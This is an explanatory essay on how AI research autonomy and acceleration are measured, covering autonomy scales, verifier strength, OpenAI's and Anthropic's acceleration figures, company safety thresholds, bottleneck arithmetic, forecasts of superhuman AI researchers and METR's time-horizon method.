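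The two papers agree on nearly all the facts, but their scales have different requirements. *AutoResearch AI* accepts that the program runs from idea to manuscript, and Ding and colleagues record that people supply the topic and the template. Ding and colleagues rate the program L4 because the released code shows results feeding back into the next step. They class this loop as mechanical, since the signal that drives it comes from inside the system, but a mechanical loop is enough for L4. *AutoResearch AI* rates the program L2, regardless of the loop or the length of the pipeline, because human researchers still have to judge whether the hypotheses mean anything, whether the experiments are valid and whether the paper is usable.

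The scales also have different rules for borderline cases, but these explain only a small part of the gap between the ratings. Ding and colleagues record the highest level that a system reaches, while *AutoResearch AI* assigns the lowest level consistent with what the system has demonstrated. The AI Scientist could not reach L3 in *AutoResearch AI* while its results need routine human checks, even on the most generous reading. It would still be at L3 on the strictest reading of Ding and colleagues' scale, because it plainly chains several stages together.

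The full labels for the two ratings are "pipeline automation under human verification" and "mechanical closed loop". Both describe a long automatic process whose results need an outside check, so the ratings nearly agree even though their numbers differ. AI Scientist-v2, a later version that got a paper through peer review at a workshop, has the same two ratings.

Takahashi also gives The AI Scientist a 4, but out of 6 and for a different reason, which is that the system writes its hypotheses in ordinary language rather than in a form fixed in advance. He limits the rating to a narrow area, where a hypothesis is usually an idea for improving a well-defined score and a computer can test it by running code. Unlike SAE, he doesn't include the range of conditions in his levels, and he expects AI to reach Level 4 on trivial problems while it is still at Level 2 on complicated ones.

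Raters can disagree even when they use the same definitions. Ding and colleagues had a second person re-rate ten of their systems, and the two raters agreed on the autonomy level of only half. This is weak evidence that the original ratings are wrong, because the second rater saw only the abstracts, which often leave out the relevant details. It is better evidence that readers can't work out a system's level from its developers' summary. Ding and colleagues treat their own levels as coarse labels.

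### Where people still come in

A simpler measure is whether people take any part after the system starts. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 had at least one point where people took part after the start or had to supply something beforehand. People usually supplied the topic. Some systems also needed a code template, an existing paper to build on, or approval for individual steps.

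This count doesn't distinguish a person who names a topic once from a person who approves every experiment. It shows that very few systems work without any human contribution, but not how much humans contribute.

In individual cases, the amount of human involvement does not follow the levels. The three systems with no human entry point are ReviewAdvisor, LLM-AutoSciLab and Proactive Reviewer, yet Ding and colleagues put Proactive Reviewer at L2 because it only reviews papers. CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020, is at L4 because it closes the loop between experiment and hypothesis, even though people choose its topic and approve individual steps. A record of when people intervened and what they decided would therefore be a better guide than the level to how much human labour a system saves.

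### Rating each task separately

A single rating is especially misleading for a large project, where AI may run some tasks and only help with others. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He and colleagues (2026) rated their use of agents in building a language model at two institutes in Zhongguancun. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a scale from L1 to L5. At L2, AI follows procedures that people specify. At L3, it manages routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At L4, it plans, carries out and revises the work within objectives that people set. At L5, it would also identify the research objectives.

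The team then agreed on a level for each task:

- **L4:** running and monitoring experiments, and deployment engineering.
- **L3:** seven other kinds of task.
- **L2:** designing the model's architecture, and designing its learning algorithms.

No contributor rated either design task above L3, and only one of the 99 ratings was L5. In one job that suited the agents well, they measured how data moved through the team's storage cluster and adjusted the training software, which made training substantially faster. Success there was easy to measure, but a new learning algorithm may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it was a good idea.

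These ratings are the opinions of people judging their own project, and another team might draw the lines elsewhere, though an outsider could check the general pattern against the project's logs. Even if every rating were perfect, the average would be of little use, because the levels are only ranked and the step from L2 to L3 may not be as large as the step from L3 to L4. Reporting only the highest level, L4, or only the lowest, L2, would leave out the most useful finding, which is that the agents had much more freedom in running experiments than in deciding what to build.

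Rating tasks separately is also closer to the original driving scale, because SAE rates the feature in use rather than the whole car. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, raise a related objection to ranking research systems by how many stages they cover. An agent that reviews papers does a different job from one that runs experiments and writes them up, and it fails in different ways, so it isn't a weaker version of the same system.

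### Autonomy and the strength of the verifier

Beneventano and colleagues argue that the autonomy a system can safely have depends on the strength, cost and speed of its verifier. A version of *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML calls this "verifier-matched autonomy" and goes further, holding that a system's apparent autonomy is meaningful only relative to the verifier available for its claims.

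Formal mathematics allows the most autonomy. Once someone has put a problem into a formal language, a proof checker can test every attempt, so the AI can search for a proof and repair its mistakes alone. In research with code and data, the AI can rerun an analysis and compare the outcomes, but people still help frame the question and judge whether the answer is new. In the physical sciences, an AI often works with a simulator or an instrument, and success only suggests that the scientific claim is true. Biology and medicine allow the least autonomy, because the decisive tests happen outside the AI system and are slow and expensive. In these fields, Beneventano and colleagues would have AI rank hypotheses, design experiments, analyse existing data and be explicit about its uncertainty.

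A test's speed matters as well as its strength. Suppose an agent proposes 50 drug targets a day and a laboratory takes three months to test each one. By the time the first experiment ends, the agent will have proposed about 4,500 targets with no result to learn from. Even if the laboratory's test is excellent, the agent's freedom to keep going is of very little use during those months.

Adding an AI critic doesn't solve the problem. A critic can flag a claim that looks unsupported or contradicts another paragraph, but it cannot tell from the text whether the experiment ran correctly. If the agent revises its paper to satisfy the critic, it improves the writing without changing the evidence. Beneventano and colleagues use the term *closure failure* for a paper that presents a matter as settled before anyone has adequately verified it. The data-to-paper system offers a partial remedy by linking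 every number in a manuscript to the line of code that produced it.

The mismatch is common among the nine systems that Ding and colleagues rated L4. Seven have mechanical loops, and the developers of an eighth claim a loop that their released material does not demonstrate. Only CAMEO has a validated loop, because it chooses each new experiment based on a physical measurement. ChatBattery, which is at L3, comes close. Its developers made and tested a material in a real laboratory, but only to confirm the final candidate, so the measurement could not correct the search along the way.

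The verifier argument is convincing as advice on how much freedom to give an AI, but the stronger claim, that autonomy has no meaning without a verifier, goes too far. A log can show who chose the question and who ran the experiment even if nobody ever checks the result. A laboratory manager would want to know that an agent had been ordering chemicals and publishing conclusions on its own, especially if nobody had verified the conclusions.

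A verifier also covers only some of what a paper claims. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person may still need to check that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. Rerunning code can confirm a number without showing that the comparison behind it was fair. Saying that a system "has a strong verifier" is therefore nearly as vague as saying that it "is autonomous". *Grading the Graders* (2026) tries to be more precise with a six-level scale that classifies a check by what it ultimately rests on and what it guarantees. Anyone who says a system "verifies" something should be able to give the level, the conditions in which the check holds, and what happens when it cannot decide. Reporting the verifier level next to the autonomy level would distinguish an agent that writes machine-checked proofs from one that writes untested hypotheses, although both may run all night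 without a human.

### Autonomous but worthless

A fully autonomous system may produce nothing of value, as King warned. Takahashi gives the extreme example of a hypothetical artificial cell with a simple genetic circuit. The cell learns by trial and error to represent its surroundings and respond in ways that keep it alive. In a broad sense it would be at Level 6, because nobody gave it a purpose, but it would be a very poor scientist.

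This is fine for a scale that only records what people do, but it becomes a serious problem when someone treats a higher level as progress. Takahashi's reasoning can lead to this, because he starts from the idea that automation is worth more the less people have to instruct it. That is true if the quality of the work stays the same. But if an hour of a chemist's advice turns a useless series of experiments into a useful one, removing the chemist raises the level and makes the experiments useless. A field staffed entirely by AIs at King's Level 5 would not even reach Cotra's adequacy if all their results were trivial or wrong, because the field would make no progress.

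*Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by defining its levels by ability as well as independence. On its scale from 0 to 5, a Level 3 system works with people and has the ability of an undergraduate or master's student. A Level 4 system needs little supervision and approaches the ability of a PhD researcher or professor, and a Level 5 system is fully independent and better than any human. A system that produces worthless work can't reach the top of this scale, but many possible systems don't fit any single level. For example, an AI that works entirely alone at the standard of a student meets Level 5's condition for independence but only Level 3's condition for ability.

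The opposite case, in which people closely supervise a highly capable system, is likely to matter more. King points out that they may do so for safety or legal reasons. If an AI designed better drug trials than any human but a doctor had to approve every step, Zhang and colleagues' scale would have no level for it. Separate ratings for capability and autonomy would describe it easily, and some scales for mathematics already rate a result's significance separately from how much the AI contributed.

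## Milestones set by AI developers and forecasters, and how far research speeds up

An AI company may define milestones to give itself a dated goal or to set a threshold for when its models need stronger safeguards. Forecasters define them because they need events specific enough to put a date on. Nearly all of these milestones concern AI research. Some describe what an AI system can do, and others describe how much it speeds up research.

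### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself two goals, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached the first. It defines an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It defines the researcher more loosely, as a system that can work, also under human supervision, to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), so that each improvement helps with the next.

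Much of the evidence in the post concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time was below human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time means 3.1 times the output. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach also counts as one agent-workday.

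OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths. But over the last six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

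These interventions don't count against the claim, because the definition allows human direction. But the definition sets no required success rate, no limit on human help and no fixed set of tasks, so a system that finished one three-day task in ten might qualify. The intervention figure also covers tasks of a working day or less, while the definition refers to tasks of a few days. OpenAI's evidence is consistent with having reached the goal, but the same data might not meet a stricter definition.

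Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Fortune (2026) specified that the success was by OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI's grading of its own work is a good reason to want an outside check, but it doesn't show that the grade is wrong. OpenAI itself published the unflattering figure about interventions, and no outsider has comparable access to its researchers' sessions. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could publish the tasks and the pass mark in advance and let outsiders grade a sample.

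### The November figures

OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. It estimated how often agents finish delegated tasks with nobody stepping in, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
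| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a large improvement in seven months, but the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 40% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 25%. If researchers learn to delegate nine routine tasks for every awkward one, the rate rises to 37% with no change in the agents. Giving each new model the same set of old tasks would separate the two effects.

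The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. At Cotra's parity, where losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans, the answer would be the whole team. These answers suggest that most respondents were well short of parity, but the question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they really had to give up colleagues.

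OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks, which groups them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

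OpenAI measured this output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts are a poor measure of planning because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up a system, which is better evidence about who makes the decisions.

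Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, its AI model. Its index weights each task by how long it would take a human, and counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude also produced some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on work that researchers chose to hand over.

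### Why speed-up differs from autonomy

None of these figures gives the speed of research. In the notation used for Cotra's stages, the speed-up from AI is P(H,A)/P(H,0), the pace of people with AI divided by the pace of people alone. This ratio does not include P(0,A), the pace of AIs alone.

A system's autonomy and its effect on the pace of research can therefore vary separately. A system that only gave a laboratory one excellent idea a week might double its pace, although people would still do all the other work. King warned that a fully autonomous system may add almost nothing. A company's research can also speed up a great deal while its agents still need constant steering, and OpenAI's staff believe this is happening there. Their impression is that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in agent use.

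### The bottleneck arithmetic

The usual reason for this warning is that the slowest part of a project limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

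In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times | A hundred times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
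| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once the AI is fast, increasing the share of work it can do speeds up research far more than making it even faster. If the AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 3.6 times. Doing that 80% a hundred times as fast raises the overall speedup to 4.8 times, while extending the tenfold gain to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9 times.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, raise the same concern about science as a whole. They analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Faster reading and writing will do little for a field if experiments are holding it back. Even so, 98% of the scientists in their survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field.

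The arithmetic is correct, so critics dispute the assumption that the work stays divided as before. The simplest reply is that AI will also improve at the remaining 20%. If that part went only twice as fast, the project in the example would take 18 days and the speed-up would be 5.6, already above the supposed limit. OpenAI reports a small example of this. Its researchers used to lose time waiting for other teams to help fix broken infrastructure, and agents turned out to be good at fixing it. Attendance at several teams' help sessions fell, and one team stopped holding them.

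Researchers can also change how they work, doing more of what has become fast so that they need less of what is still slow. Suppose the 20 slow days are large experiments, and doubling the amount of analysis beforehand would make half of them unnecessary. At a hundred times the old speed, the doubled analysis takes 1.6 days and the remaining experiments take 10. The project is then 8.6 times faster, even though each experiment takes as long as before. A team can also run several projects at once, so that its yearly output grows by more than the speed of any one project. This works well if the slow part is waiting for a colleague's approval, but not if all the projects need the same chips.

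Chips are the most serious bottleneck in AI research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had more experiments in mind than they had chips to run.

The counterargument is that research can find ways to do more with the same chips. A training method that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many experiments of the same size, and Eth and Davidson's case for a runaway speed-up depends on such gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource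 for AI research.

Part of this algorithmic progress may depend on having more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company whose chip supply stopped growing would stop making such gains. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a runaway speed-up but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle how large the effect is.

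The bottleneck argument is a good reason not to read 3.1 agent-workdays as a fourfold speed-up. It is a much weaker reason to expect a permanent limit on the speed-up, because nobody knows which tasks will remain hard to automate or how far researchers can work around them.

### How fast research is going at Anthropic

In July, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on how much AI accelerates AI research and found weaknesses in each kind. Most benchmarks of AI research report no human baseline, or only a score for 8 or 40 hours of human work. The benchmark problems are also often simpler than those at the leading companies, where an agent would have to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. Comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI would be ideal, but such experiments are very difficult to run accurately. Researchers' own estimates are easier to get but rely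 on their impressions.

METR then studied a company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was how quickly Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks of well-defined tasks, which it estimated at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

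Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

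Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. One way to get this figure is to attribute 80% of a twofold acceleration to AI on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Under the bottleneck formula, if human labour takes 80 days of a 100-day project and computing takes the rest, making the labour 1.7 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only about 1.5. The labour would have to be about twice as fast to make the project 1.7 times faster.

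Outsiders have a rival explanation for the speedup in Anthropic's models, which is that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as OpenAI, but a year later. AI models improved faster from 2024, when companies began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration around that time on most of the measures it examined. In a comment added late in 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

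This explanation fits the public data. Each company's progress sped up once, by a similar amount, and then continued at a roughly steady rate, whereas AI that kept accelerating its own development should make the line curve upwards. The explanation is also consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. But METR drew on internal data and interviews that nostalgebraist has not seen, and its 80% figure refers to the situation now. Readers can't properly compare the two views because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

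### Speed-up as a safety threshold

The result matters beyond forecasting because AI companies' safety rules cover research automation. Anthropic's rules of July 2026 set a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's paraphrase, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI's contribution is a plausible cause of the speed-up. The second condition excludes a speed-up that comes from buying more chips. A company could cross this threshold while people still direct every project.

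Anthropic has come very close to a twofold speed-up, and may have passed it. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

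In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

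A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that waits for a clear measurement above 2 could pass that threshold long before it reacts, so such a rule would work better if it took effect when the company could no longer rule out a doubling.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use milestones that combine research speed with AI ability. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "high" capability for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" capability requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI has since updated its standards for monitoring, alignment and security.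 In its September post, OpenAI claims to have reached the intern milestone, and the only critical capability it raises as a possibility for Astra is in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has an acceleration level, reached when AI has substantially sped up progress compared with the past. Its automation level requires AI that can fully replace any Google team working on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds as not reached. The three companies' positions are hard to rank because they use different tests (a fivefold, a twofold and a "substantial" speed-up) and each company measures itself against its own past.

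### What pretraining loss can show

A common measure would help, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. The *pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

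In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year.

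The curve shows that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly, but not why, since more chips, better ideas from people and better ideas from AI would all lower the loss in the same way. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes could explain most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but regards it as the default explanation until there is a better one.

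Researchers interviewed in OpenAI's November report credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI labour may explain some of the latest part of the fall but not much of its beginning. A better test, which only OpenAI could run, would be to train a model with the 2025 methods on 2026 chips, to separate out the contribution of computing power, and then to trace where each of the newer methods came from.

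Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss broke sharply from its trend but two capability indexes did not. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

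### The AI Futures Project's sequence

Forecasters have to turn this evidence into dates. The AI Futures Project first set out its milestones with a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, in which AI first automates coding, then AI research, and soon afterwards surpasses people at everything. Its present sequence has these main steps:

- **Automated Coder:** AI is worth more to a company's coding than all its human software engineers.
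- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AIs alone are worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, comes after these steps. The first two steps compare whole workforces, as Cotra's parity does, and SAR sets a higher bar because the comparison is with the best possible human team. The step from coding to research depends largely on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

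The forecast dates have shifted. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had reached late 2029 before Kokotajlo and colleagues brought it forward to mid-2028 in the spring of 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added an estimate based on how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The forecasters now prefer this to their earlier method, which relied on time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace every engineer.

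In this method, the forecaster estimates how long the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) takes to double, then extends the trend. In a hypothetical example, if engineers were working 1.5 times as fast and the extra speed doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The forecaster still has to decide how large a speed-up corresponds to an Automated Coder.

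METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, all the authors expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
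| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of runaway software progress | some time in 2027 |
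| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Several of the methods draw on the same recent speed-up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's acceleration proved to be a delayed benefit of reinforcement learning, several of these dates would move later together. The third method extrapolates a measure that Claude helped to rate and that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

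The February date is the most fragile. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the model. Keeping only the simulated futures that match this speed-up leaves a small, unusual subset to forecast from. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. They have looked for why the model went wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

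Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in the companies' own work with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gaps between the companies' figures and the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than a hundredfold and are growing.

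Naam's comparison is strong evidence that benchmark results do not reflect daily research. It weakens the November forecasts less, because they rest mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which AI can raise even while failing at many long tasks. However, METR measured that pace on well-defined tasks too. Naam's figures suggest that gains on such tasks might carry over poorly to research with unclear goals. If so, a company could double its rate of improvement on benchmarks and still be much further from a Superhuman AI Researcher than the extrapolations imply.

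## Matching human researchers on tasks with a score

Most direct comparisons between AI and human researchers use tasks that a program can score, such as making a piece of code run faster. A claim that AI "matches human researchers" on such a task can mean different things. The humans may be students or leading specialists, they may know the code well or be new to it, and they may have had an afternoon or a month. The AI's result may be its average attempt or the best of fifty.

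### RE-Bench and the effect of time

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, which METR published in 2024, tested people and AI agents on seven research engineering problems, such as speeding up a program that runs on AI chips and fine-tuning an old language model to answer questions. Both groups started with a working solution, one to six H100 chips and a way to check their score. The 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of the attempts, and in 24% they matched or beat a strong solution that METR had prepared.

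| Total time per problem | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agents |

The 32 hours are the combined time of separate attempts, and the human result is the best score among them, in effect the best of four experts with eight hours each. It measures the benefit of asking four people and keeping the best answer, which may differ from the benefit of giving one person four times as long.

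The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but the agents produced new ones more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent. On the chip-programming problem, both models found better solutions than all nine experts who tried it.

Counting only the best attempt is fair when a scorer can identify it at low cost. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs, and if the scorer is reliable, the failures waste only time and money. Without such a scorer, somebody has to read all 20 results and may choose the wrong one, so the 5% success rate is a better measure of how useful the agent is.

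The best models have improved greatly since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Extra time still brings smaller and smaller gains, at least for some agents. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes an agent for MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions where the goal is a score that would have earned a medal against the human entrants. The agent reached medal standard in 70.7% of them with 24 hours each and in 76.0% with 48 hours, a gain of about four medals.

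### Who the humans are

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people METR hires for these comparisons as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents and have little or no prior knowledge of the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had worked on the same code for a year would often be much faster, so an AI that beats METR's hires may still be slower than the person it would replace.

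Expert scores can also be low. On PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers from scratch, human experts scored 41% on a subset of the papers. The best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on the same subset, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). An agent could therefore match the experts while failing more than half of the test.

Human-only baselines are also getting harder to define. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let the experts in RE-Bench use language models, which probably made them faster and the baseline harder to beat. In METR's pilot two years later, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI. They had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight,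 a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares people using two generations of AI, so it cannot show how either model compares with a person working alone.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A *time horizon* replaces the question of who won with the length of task that an AI can manage. It is the length, in skilled-human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR first times people on a large set of tasks. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. One way to write the curve is

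*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. The fitting procedure looks for the *h* and *b* that best match the agent's passes and failures.

Suppose two invented agents both have a horizon of eight hours, but *b* is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second:

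| Length of task for a person | First agent's success rate | Second agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

The first agent succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, while the second does so only on half-hour tasks. A company that needs reliable work would much prefer the first, although a chart of 50% horizons would show no difference between them.

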